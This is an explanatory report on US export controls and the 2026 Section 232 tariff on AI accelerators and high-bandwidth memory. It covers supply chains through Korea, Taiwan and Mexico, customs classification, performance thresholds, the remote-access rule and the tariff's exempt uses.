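# Tariffs and Export Controls on AI Chips and High-Bandwidth Memory

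## How an AI chip is made and where it crosses borders

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, above all to China. It also restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Since January 2026 it has charged a 25 percent duty on some of the same AI chips when they enter the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides whether to license the export of a given chip to a given buyer. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) lets imported chips in and collects the duty.

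The duty is narrow for now. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the duty exempts chips for American data centres but leaves room for a wider tariff on all semiconductors and the products that contain them. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has warned Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers of rates up to 100 percent if they do not build in the United States, but by early December 2026 the government had not imposed any such tariff. What a wider duty would cover depends on the form in which goods reach the American border. That form depends on how companies make an accelerator, the kind of processor used for AI, in a process that spans at least three countries.

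### Design and logic

An accelerator begins as a design. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators to sell, while Google and Amazon design them mainly for their own data centres. All four are American companies that outsource manufacturing, and they send their designs to the manufacturer as data. Tariffs apply to goods, not ideas (Miller, 2025, *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*), so customs officers have nothing to assess at this stage.

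The manufacturer is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies, the small rectangles that do the computing. For AI chips the foundry is nearly always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. The relevant market share for these chips is TSMC's share of the world's advanced fabrication, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimates at about 90 percent. TSMC's share of all foundry work is lower because older processes have more suppliers. According to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), TSMC took 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, puts TSMC's share at 44 percent for the year, using a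 definition that also counts chipmakers that manufacture for themselves.

Capacity and production time both limit output. Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies are fabricated about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. TrendForce described TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines (the names mark successive generations of process) as fully booked in the second quarter. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that capacity on the newer 2-nanometre lines was also short, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of it.

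TSMC plans to build 13 advanced plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of the company's October earnings call. Its second plant in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. But Miller observed in 2025 that the United States had hardly any capacity for packaging, the step that turns a bare die into a usable component, so many American-made chips go abroad for packaging and return as imports.

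### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is a premium form of DRAM, the working memory in computers. The maker stacks several memory dies, which gives the processor a much wider channel to its data than ordinary memory modules do. Only three companies supply it in quantity: SK hynix and Samsung, both Korean, and Micron, which is American. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their shares in the second quarter of 2026 as 50, 33 and 18 percent (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). A year earlier SK hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15.

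Korean production is also geographically concentrated. SK hynix makes memory at Icheon and Cheongju, and Samsung's main plants are in the region around Seoul. Financial News' *AI Reshapes the Semiconductor Export Map* (2026), using Bank of Korea data, reports that the capital region accounted for 82.3 percent of Korean semiconductor production in 2024 and neighbouring Chungcheong for 14.7 percent.

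HBM output is limited partly because HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for the same production capacity. Memory makers have moved capacity to HBM as AI demand has grown, which has made ordinary DRAM scarce too. In March, S&P Global (2026) collected analyst forecasts that SK hynix's average price for ordinary DRAM would rise 265 percent over the year. A memory maker that expands HBM now gives up sales of a product whose price is rising steeply, so HBM supply is less likely to grow quickly than demand alone would suggest.

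The HBM then leaves Korea, normally the first time any physical part of the accelerator crosses a border. It seldom goes straight to the United States. *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026), citing a Bank of Korea study, reports that SK hynix's Korean plants sent 50 percent of their memory exports to Taiwan over the past year and 41 percent to China and Hong Kong, while the United States accounted for 69 percent of the company's revenue. These percentages cover both HBM and ordinary DRAM, so they do not measure the HBM route alone. The central bank judges that "a substantial portion" of the HBM sent to Taiwan ends up in the United States. Taiwan's share of Korea's chip exports rose from 9 percent in 2022 to 19.9 percent in 2025.

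### Advanced packaging

Advanced packaging, done in Taiwan, joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks into one working accelerator. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The packager sets the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, which carries data between them, and then mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to a circuit board. Epoch AI's methodology describes CoWoS as the packaging for virtually all high-end AI accelerators and places it about eight weeks before shipment, so all the HBM has to be on hand by that step.

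TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so every figure is an outside estimate. The estimates show steep growth. Epoch AI uses industry reports of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. For 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000, with outside packaging firms adding 50,000 to 60,000 more. Even so, supply in June fell about 20 percent short of demand, and investors expected a gap of around 10 percent at the end of the year. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* summarises a DigiTimes report that Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's capacity.

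Epoch AI tried to determine which of the three inputs limited production in 2025. It estimated how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon produced, calculated the wafers, memory and packaging those chips would have needed, and divided by world supply, adjusting the dates for the weeks between each step and shipment. The four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but they were already using nearly all the HBM and packaging, so output could grow only as fast as suppliers added capacity. The percentages are rough because Epoch AI infers chip volumes from company revenues and assumed prices, but errors of that kind are too small to account for the gap. Logic has since become scarce too, with TSMC's most advanced lines fully booked in 2026.

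Packaging also matters for tariffs because an HBM stack stops being a separate article with its own price, invoice and shipping papers. It crosses every later border as part of an accelerator, a board or a server.

### Boards, servers and the route to the United States

The finished package goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the servers into a rack. Taiwanese contract manufacturers do most of this assembly. Three of the largest, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, are adding plants in the United States and Mexico, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a current rack, holds 18 compute trays, each with four accelerators and two general-purpose processors. That makes 72 accelerators per rack, plus cooling, power and networking equipment.

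Accelerators rarely reach the United States as loose chips. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, finds that American imports under the customs code for graphics processors are far lower than TSMC's output for Nvidia would imply. The note suggests one plausible explanation is that the chips are often already on cards or inside servers when they cross the border. This is consistent with a CSIS figure that servers made up about 72 percent of the value of American imports of graphics processors in 2025.

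Most of these servers come either directly from Taiwan or through Mexico, where Taiwanese companies ship servers or parts of servers, finish assembling them and truck them north. Taiwan supplied 36 percent of American server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5 percent, though Mexico was ahead in the second quarter, according to figures from the Mexican bank Banamex reported in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Vietnam is a distant third. China's share of American purchases of computer equipment, which was 60.4 percent in 2017, had fallen to 2 percent.

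Mexico exported $82.9 billion of servers in those six months, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Mexico’s Server Boom Reshapes AI Data Center Supply Chains* (2026), and 93.9 percent of its server exports over the preceding year went to the United States. It also imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan. The difference includes imported boards, processors and other parts, which enter under other customs codes, so it does not measure the value of Mexican work. Mexico News Daily's *How Taiwanese imports are fueling Mexico’s record tech exports* quotes a commentator who regards the Mexican stage as assembly, useful for jobs but well short of an integrated industry. The economist Waugh, whose research the Minneapolis Fed describes, believes that some AI-related trade between Mexico and the United States crosses the border several times.

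An HBM stack from Icheon can go to Taiwan as memory, then to Mexico inside a compute tray, and then to Texas inside a rack. It goes through US customs only when it enters Texas, and by then it has no separate invoice.

### The customs vocabulary

An importer who brings a rack into the United States has to tell CBP what it is, what it is worth and where it comes from, and these facts determine the duty.

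Every traded good has a tariff classification code. The first six digits come from the Harmonized System, which nearly all countries share, and each country adds further digits. Countries set duty rates by code, so two products containing the same chip can face different rates. The table lists the codes that matter most for AI hardware. Its examples of goods under the three codes for computers come from de Soyres and colleagues.

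| Code | What it covers | Example | Typical crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542 | Integrated circuits, including memory | HBM stacks | Korea to Taiwan |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Graphics cards | Taiwan to Mexico or the United States |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Server baseboards that carry several accelerators | Taiwan to Mexico or the United States |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Compute trays, complete servers, racks | Taiwan to Mexico, Taiwan or Mexico to the United States |

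The boundaries between the codes are less firm than a table makes them look. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan both recorded about $13 billion of trade with each other under the three customs codes for computers combined. De Soyres and colleagues found that the American figures placed most of it under 8471.50, while the Taiwanese figures showed more under each of the other two codes. This mismatch is a serious problem for any duty that applies to one code but not its neighbour.

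Customs value is usually the price the buyer pays for the goods, and most duties are a percentage of that value (*ad valorem*). The price of a finished article includes assembly, testing and profit as well as parts. U.S. Customs and Border Protection once ruled on a prefabricated data centre that sold for about $1.99 million and had 91,547 components worth about $1.13 million together. A 25 percent duty on the full value would come to roughly $498,000. Charging the same rate on the components alone would yield about $283,000 and require a list of all 91,547 with their prices.

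Country of origin is the third and least intuitive. Goods do not necessarily originate in the country they ship from. For special tariffs, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) asks whether the work done in a country substantially transformed the article, giving it a new name, character or use. CBP's March 2026 ruling, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement*, applied this test to the GB300 NVL72. Pegatron planned to bring compute trays from Taiwan to Mexico, put them in racks, add cooling, power, switches and cables, test the result and ship it to the United States. CBP held that the trays gave the rack its character and that the Mexican work did not turn them into something new, so the rack's origin was Taiwan.

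The same rack nevertheless qualified for preferential treatment under the North American trade agreement, the USMCA. The agreement treats certain digital processing units under code 8471.50 as North American when they arrive from a member country, regardless of where they were made. One rack can therefore count as Taiwanese for a special tariff and as North American for the trade agreement. The ordinary rate for code 8471.50 is zero, so any tariff on a server comes from additional duties, which CBP's ruling did not cover.

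### Few suppliers, and what that is worth to a government

A production step with few suppliers is a chokepoint. Any government that can control those suppliers has leverage, because buyers who lose access have no other source. How much leverage depends on how long it would take to build an alternative, which is years for advanced logic, HBM and packaging. If three companies make HBM and all three comply with an export control, the buyers it restricts cannot get HBM.

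With import duties it is harder to say who holds the advantage. The United States is the customer whose loss would hurt the Korean and Taiwanese suppliers most, as SK hynix's revenue shows, but those suppliers sell something that American companies cannot get elsewhere. The litigator John B. Quinn argues in The Korea Times' *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* that Seoul can bargain because the United States has no domestic substitute for Korean memory, though Korea's position will weaken as the United States finds other partners or builds its own supply. Quinn was urging Korean companies to press for written terms while they could, and his argument suits that purpose, but market shares support it. SK hynix lost 14 points of the HBM market in a year, while Samsung gained 18 and Micron, the one American supplier, lost 3. The two Korean companies' combined share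 rose from 79 to 83 percent, so buyers had more choice between suppliers but depended slightly more on Korea.

TSMC has rivals in logic and packaging, but they do not yet have much volume. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Even so, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported in October that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly. Intel also offers a packaging technology, EMIB-T, that competes with TSMC's CoWoS, and is preparing to scale up for customers' 2027 products. When an analyst asked whether TSMC would help customers who chose Intel and then ran short, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, hinted that it would, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. His casual offer suggests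 that TSMC is not worried about losing its hold on packaging.

Chinese substitutes matter most for export controls, and they are furthest along in the less demanding products. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, raised its share of the world DRAM market from 4 to 10 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research's HBM figures list no Chinese company. Counterpoint expects CXMT's overall DRAM share to slip as the Korean makers begin supplying HBM4, the newest generation, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

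## How export controls act on accelerators and memory

Korean and Taiwanese market shares give the United States leverage over China only if American law applies to plants abroad, such as a memory plant in Icheon or a foundry in Taiwan. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the legal authority, which BIS exercises through the Export Administration Regulations. These list accelerators under entry 3A090, computers built around them under 4A090, and standalone HBM under 3A090.c. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, its destination and the buyer's ultimate owner.

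### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS first required licences for sending the strongest accelerators to China in October 2022. Exporters complained that they could calculate the original performance measure in several ways, and a year later BIS replaced it with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of the computation in a neural network. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry usually counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number. Because the formula multiplies by bit length, a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers has the same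 TPP at either precision.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.

Nvidia's H200 shows how this works. Its peak rate is about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 19.5. The thresholds come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

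| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A quarter-size version would have a TPP of about 4,000 and fall below that threshold, yet a buyer could link four of them and recover most of the computing power. The smaller chip would still fall under 3A090.a because its density would remain 19.5. A designer can lower the density by spreading the same computing power over more silicon, but that makes each chip more expensive.

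Designers have built chips to fall just below the control thresholds. Nvidia's H20, made for China, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it narrowly misses both sets of thresholds in 3A090.b. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth. TPP measures only arithmetic performance, but many AI tasks, especially running a trained model, are limited mainly by how fast data reaches the processor.

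Two provisions relax the thresholds. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt from 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, which excludes most gaming cards from the controls. For 3A090.b chips, and for consumer chips above 4,800, the 2023 rule let exporters ship to China if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to most countries in three American watch-list groups, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia. One of these, Country Group D:5, covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS generally presumed that it would approve applications for destinations outside D:5 and Macau. It presumed denial for China until January 2026, when it began to review sales of H200-class chips case by case, as Baker McKenzie's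 *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes.

Licence requirements depend on a company's ownership as well as its location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence just as its parent in Shenzhen does. BIS restated this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which dates the requirement to November 2023.

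### Goods made in Taiwan and Korea

The United States can control the export of an HBM stack from Icheon to Shenzhen, even if the stack never enters the US, through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made article can fall under US export law because of the technology used to make it. BIS has written several versions for different goods and buyers. The version for advanced computing covers an article if it is on the relevant part of the control list and is either the direct product of specified American technology or software, or made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Whether a covered article needs a licence then depends on its destination and buyer, so the same stack needs one for Shenzhen but not for TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan.

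The technology test excludes almost nothing in practice. In a related rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS found American tools so common in chip plants that it presumes every integrated circuit has passed through at least one. Under the version that BIS kept in November 2026, a controlled chip made abroad also remains subject to US rules inside a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rules therefore cover a rack that Pegatron assembles in Mexico from Taiwanese trays.

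In comments on the 2022 controls, some companies warned that foreign manufacturers would break the rules because they could not understand them or could not find out where their products would end up. BIS answered that most transactions fail one of the tests quickly, and offered a model certificate that suppliers can pass along the chain. Other companies predicted that foreign firms would redesign their products to avoid American technology. BIS declined to narrow the rules but promised to watch for this. For now the risk is greater for ordinary components than for accelerators, because TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix have no ready replacement for American tools at the leading edge.

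A foundry faces a harder problem than a chip seller, because it may not know what a customer's die will become. According to CSIS, TSMC made more than two million processor dies for an intermediary that ended up with Huawei, which TSMC was not allowed to supply. BIS responded with a rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced logic chips are 3A090.a data-centre chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status, or a trusted foundry or packager vouches for the finished chip's characteristics.

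BIS tightened that presumption in November 2026. It removed two ways for designers with a base or a parent company in the watch-list countries to overcome the presumption, and it now requires a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination for a designer without the right status. The change affects companies well outside China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorised" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

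### The control on loose HBM

Until December 2024, a Chinese company could not buy an H200 but could buy the kind of memory it uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to that memory. It sets the threshold by memory bandwidth density, which is the bandwidth of a stack or package in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Memory with a density above 2 needs a licence if it is going to China, Macau or another D:5 country, or to a company based in one of them, wherever it is delivered.

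Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the control's density threshold. An HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second on a footprint of a little over 100 square millimetres, a density of about 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A common GDDR6 chip, the memory in gaming cards, manages about 0.4. The control therefore does not cover ordinary memory, which matters to Korea because China is one of SK hynix's largest memory markets. BIS chose density over total bandwidth for much the same reason as it did with processors, since a designer could otherwise avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

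The foreign direct product rule extends the control to Korean HBM stacks, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. BIS presumes approval when a non-Chinese company applies to bring HBM into China, for instance to a plant it owns there, and presumes denial for all other applicants.

Once a packager joins HBM to a processor, 3A090.c no longer applies. The package counts as a processor if processing is its dominant function, and its own TPP and performance density determine whether it needs a licence. BIS reasoned that the rules for finished chips already cover the danger, and that its concern was memory a Chinese firm could put into its own chip. A stack that carries only a thin logic die to manage its connections still counts as memory and needs a licence.

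Under this treatment, a package with plenty of HBM and a weak processor may fall below every 3A090 threshold, and a buyer in China could then try to remove the memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in 2025 that suppliers were doing this with cheap logic dies and solder that melts at a low temperature. To close this gap, regulators would have to examine the memory inside a package as well as the package's processing power. A tariff on chip content would face the same difficulty.

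The HBM rule does require such counting under an exception for companies that use Chinese packaging plants. The exception covers memory with a density below 3.3, roughly the older HBM2 generation. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country, sell directly to the designer of the finished chip, and ship straight to the packaging plant. If an American or allied company runs the plant, it confirms in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent the chips to the designer. Any other plant must return the chips to the seller, who counts the stacks and compares the total with the number shipped. If the numbers differ by more than 1 percent, the seller must stop further shipments until it resolves the discrepancy, and must report to BIS if it cannot do so within 60 days. The finished chips must generally stay below the 3A090 thresholds.

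BIS expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year. The system works because the volumes are small, the product is old, and one company handles the goods before and after packaging. None of these conditions applies when a customs officer inspects a rack of 72 accelerators.

### How many accelerators Chinese firms can build

BIS said it controlled memory because Chinese accelerators relied on imported HBM, and restricting it would slow China's attempts to make its own advanced AI chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best-known Chinese accelerator of 2025, needs eight HBM stacks, so a company with two million stacks can build at most 250,000 of these accelerators, however many processor dies it has.

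Huawei prepared for the ban by stockpiling HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that it had acquired about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the control took effect, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. How long the stockpile lasts depends on how fast Huawei can build accelerators, and estimates of that vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, as head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

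Some of the difference comes from what each source counted. A 910C contains two processor dies, so a count of dies is twice a count of finished chips. Kessler was describing production capacity, while Huawei could also use dies that TSMC had made. The disagreement still matters for policy. At 200,000 accelerators a year, the stockpile would last eight years, and a shortage of logic chips would hold Huawei back. At 600,000 a year, it would last less than three years, and China would soon depend on what it could make itself.

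CXMT is the company most likely to fill the gap. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and concluded that memory would become the main bottleneck. Huawei was more optimistic and announced the same month that its next Ascend chips would use HBM of its own design. Market figures from 2026 show CXMT's share of the DRAM market growing, so it can make ordinary memory at scale. Counterpoint Research's HBM figures from that year do not list CXMT, which rules out a large supply but not early production, since rounding could hide a share of 1 percent or less.

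High prices for ordinary DRAM give CXMT, like its Korean rivals, a reason to hesitate before expanding HBM production. The Chinese government strongly wants domestic accelerators, so it may push CXMT to expand anyway.

### Chipmaking equipment and Korean plants in China

The controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep Chinese firms from making the chips they cannot buy. The December 2024 rule added machines that are important specifically for HBM. Thousands of tiny vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, link the memory dies in an HBM stack. BIS now controls the equipment that etches the deep, narrow holes for these vias and the equipment that later thins the back of the wafer to expose them. A Chinese memory maker without enough of these machines can make ordinary DRAM but will struggle to stack it in volume.

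BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment after finding that Chinese buyers had kept purchasing tools made outside the United States with American technology. The extension exempts countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, the two largest foreign suppliers. Korea and Taiwan are not exempt, so Korean toolmakers selling to restricted Chinese plants may need American permission.

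Korean chipmakers are also exposed through their plants in China, where Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. The equipment rules apply to a plant in China regardless of its owner. For about two years both companies were "validated end users", a status that lets approved sites receive listed goods without individual licences. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw their status at the end of the year. It said it would license equipment to keep existing plants running but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. The companies then obtained annual approvals for 2026.

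An annual approval lets a plant keep operating but discourages investment in it. HBM needs good DRAM dies, and a DRAM plant that cannot move to newer processes falls behind within a few years. The policy therefore pushes the Korean makers to put new HBM capacity in Korea or the United States. This helps export control by keeping the technology out of China. It also means that almost any increase in HBM supply will come from plants whose output could face an American import duty.

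### Chinese firms renting chips abroad

Through the mid-2020s, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best accelerators, but it could apparently rent time on them in someone else's data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve this demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

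The BIS interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send controlled chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a company based in China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and this agrees with the H200's TPP calculated above. The control does not cover loose HBM, which cannot be rented as computing power.

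The obligation continues after delivery, so an operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese firm must get a licence then. Suppliers must warn buyers of this and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including the customers' ownership. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, if the company files for the exemption.

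The threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones that share work. A Chinese company could perhaps rent smaller amounts of computing power from unrelated operators and stay below the threshold at each. That would help little in training a large model, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but it might be enough to run many copies of a trained one.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely points of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports on the chips, including TPP, quantity and final destination. The United Arab Emirates has a separate requirement with an exception for pre-approved companies. BIS lists import restrictions among the possible penalties for governments that tolerate evasion.

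BIS's authority to regulate rentals is disputed. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity falls outside the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power, which implies that BIS thought it did not already have it. The government was also divided. In an unusual line, the announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

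BIS now says that such rentals have been unlawful since 2023, when it barred shipments to third countries "for an entity" based in China. The text of that 2023 rule makes the claim hard to accept. A commenter had warned that Chinese users could get around the controls through cloud services, and BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still evaluating how to respond. If the rule had already banned the practice, BIS could have said so. On the agency's current reading, operators who rented to Chinese customers before November 2026 may already have broken the law.

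Congress could settle the question. The House has passed a remote-access bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, and senators are considering proposals on licence reviews, chip tracking and closer alignment with allies' controls, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. BIS is taking comments on its own rule until 19 January.

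## The 25 percent duty on some finished accelerators

President Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty on 14 January 2026 in Proclamation 11002, and CBP began collecting it the next day. It applies to certain goods that contain a processor within one of two narrow performance bands, unless the importer declares an exempt use. Faster chips, including those in the newest AI servers, are not subject to the duty. Export controls on accelerators, by contrast, have no upper limit, so any chip above the threshold needs a licence.

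The duty rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds threaten national security. Commerce opened its investigation of semiconductors in April 2025 and sent Trump its report on 22 December. It has not published the report, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), so outsiders know the findings mainly from the summary in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Commerce found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. Trump has imposed the narrow duty that Commerce recommended for the period of trade negotiations, but not the broader tariff, at a "significant" rate,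 that it recommended for afterward.

### Three customs codes and two performance bands

Goods owe the duty only if they meet a customs test and a technical test. The customs test limits the duty to the three computer codes, 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. To meet the technical test, the article must be a logic chip, or contain one, that falls inside one of these bands on both measures:

- TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with memory bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s)
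- TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with memory bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 GB/s

The duty uses the same TPP formula as the export rules. Memory bandwidth means the total rate at which data moves between the processor and its DRAM. The total covers HBM inside the package and graphics memory on the circuit board, but not memory that the processor reaches over a network or other interconnect.

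The table applies the bands to five accelerators, using the manufacturers' published specifications.

| Accelerator | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | about 3,350 | Outside: memory too slow |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Inside the first band |
| AMD MI300X | about 20,900 | 5,300 | Outside: memory too slow |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Inside the second band |
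| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Outside: above both bands |

The H100 and H200 have the same computing power, and so do AMD's two chips. In each pair, one chip is taxed and the other is not because their HBM differs. The proclamation puts no duty on HBM itself, but the memory inside an accelerator can determine whether the importer owes 25 percent on the whole product. White & Case infers from the bands that the government was targeting the H200 and the MI325X, which it had decided to license for sale to China.

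Under the proclamation's definition, an importer adds up the performance of the processing units on one integrated circuit, not of all the circuits in a server. White & Case also reads the test as applying to a component. A server with eight H200s is therefore inside the band, even though the chips' combined TPP of about 127,000 is far above either band. Its importer owes 25 percent of the value of the whole server, including the general-purpose processors, power supplies and casing, which would be $75,000 on a $300,000 server.

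The customs test leaves a gap at the other end of the size range. Proclamation 11002 does not cover code 8542.31, which is for processors imported as loose integrated circuits and appears in NCBFAA's *USTR Responds to China's Trade Policies for Semiconductor Industry* (2025), a notice from the American customs brokers' association. If CBP classified a bare H200 package under that code, the importer would owe nothing, but would owe 25 percent on the same chip mounted on a board. Few accelerators enter the country unmounted, so the gap probably costs little revenue today.

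Several common ways of reducing a duty do not work here. Importers still owe the 25 percent on a server that qualifies for preferential treatment under the USMCA. Those who later export the goods cannot claim a refund, known as drawback. Importers also cannot reduce the duty by first moving the goods into a foreign trade zone, a site on American soil where companies can store and process imports before formally entering them. Accelerators subject to the duty must take "privileged foreign status" on admission to a zone, which fixes their customs treatment before anyone can build them into something else.

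### The exempt uses

Importers must declare the status of everything they bring in under the three codes, even goods that owe nothing. They do this by adding a second code to the customs entry. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), 9903.79.01 means that the 25 percent is due, and 9903.79.02 means that the article fails the technical test. Codes 9903.79.03 to 9903.79.09 each stand for an exempt use:

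- data centres in the United States
- repairs or replacements
- research and development
- startups
- consumer electronics outside data centres, which includes gaming, workstations and cars
- civil industrial uses outside data centres, such as factory robots
- the public sector

All of these uses must take place in the United States. The Commerce Secretary can add others that strengthen the American technology supply chain. White & Case notes that the January instructions did not specify how importers should prove the use they claim.

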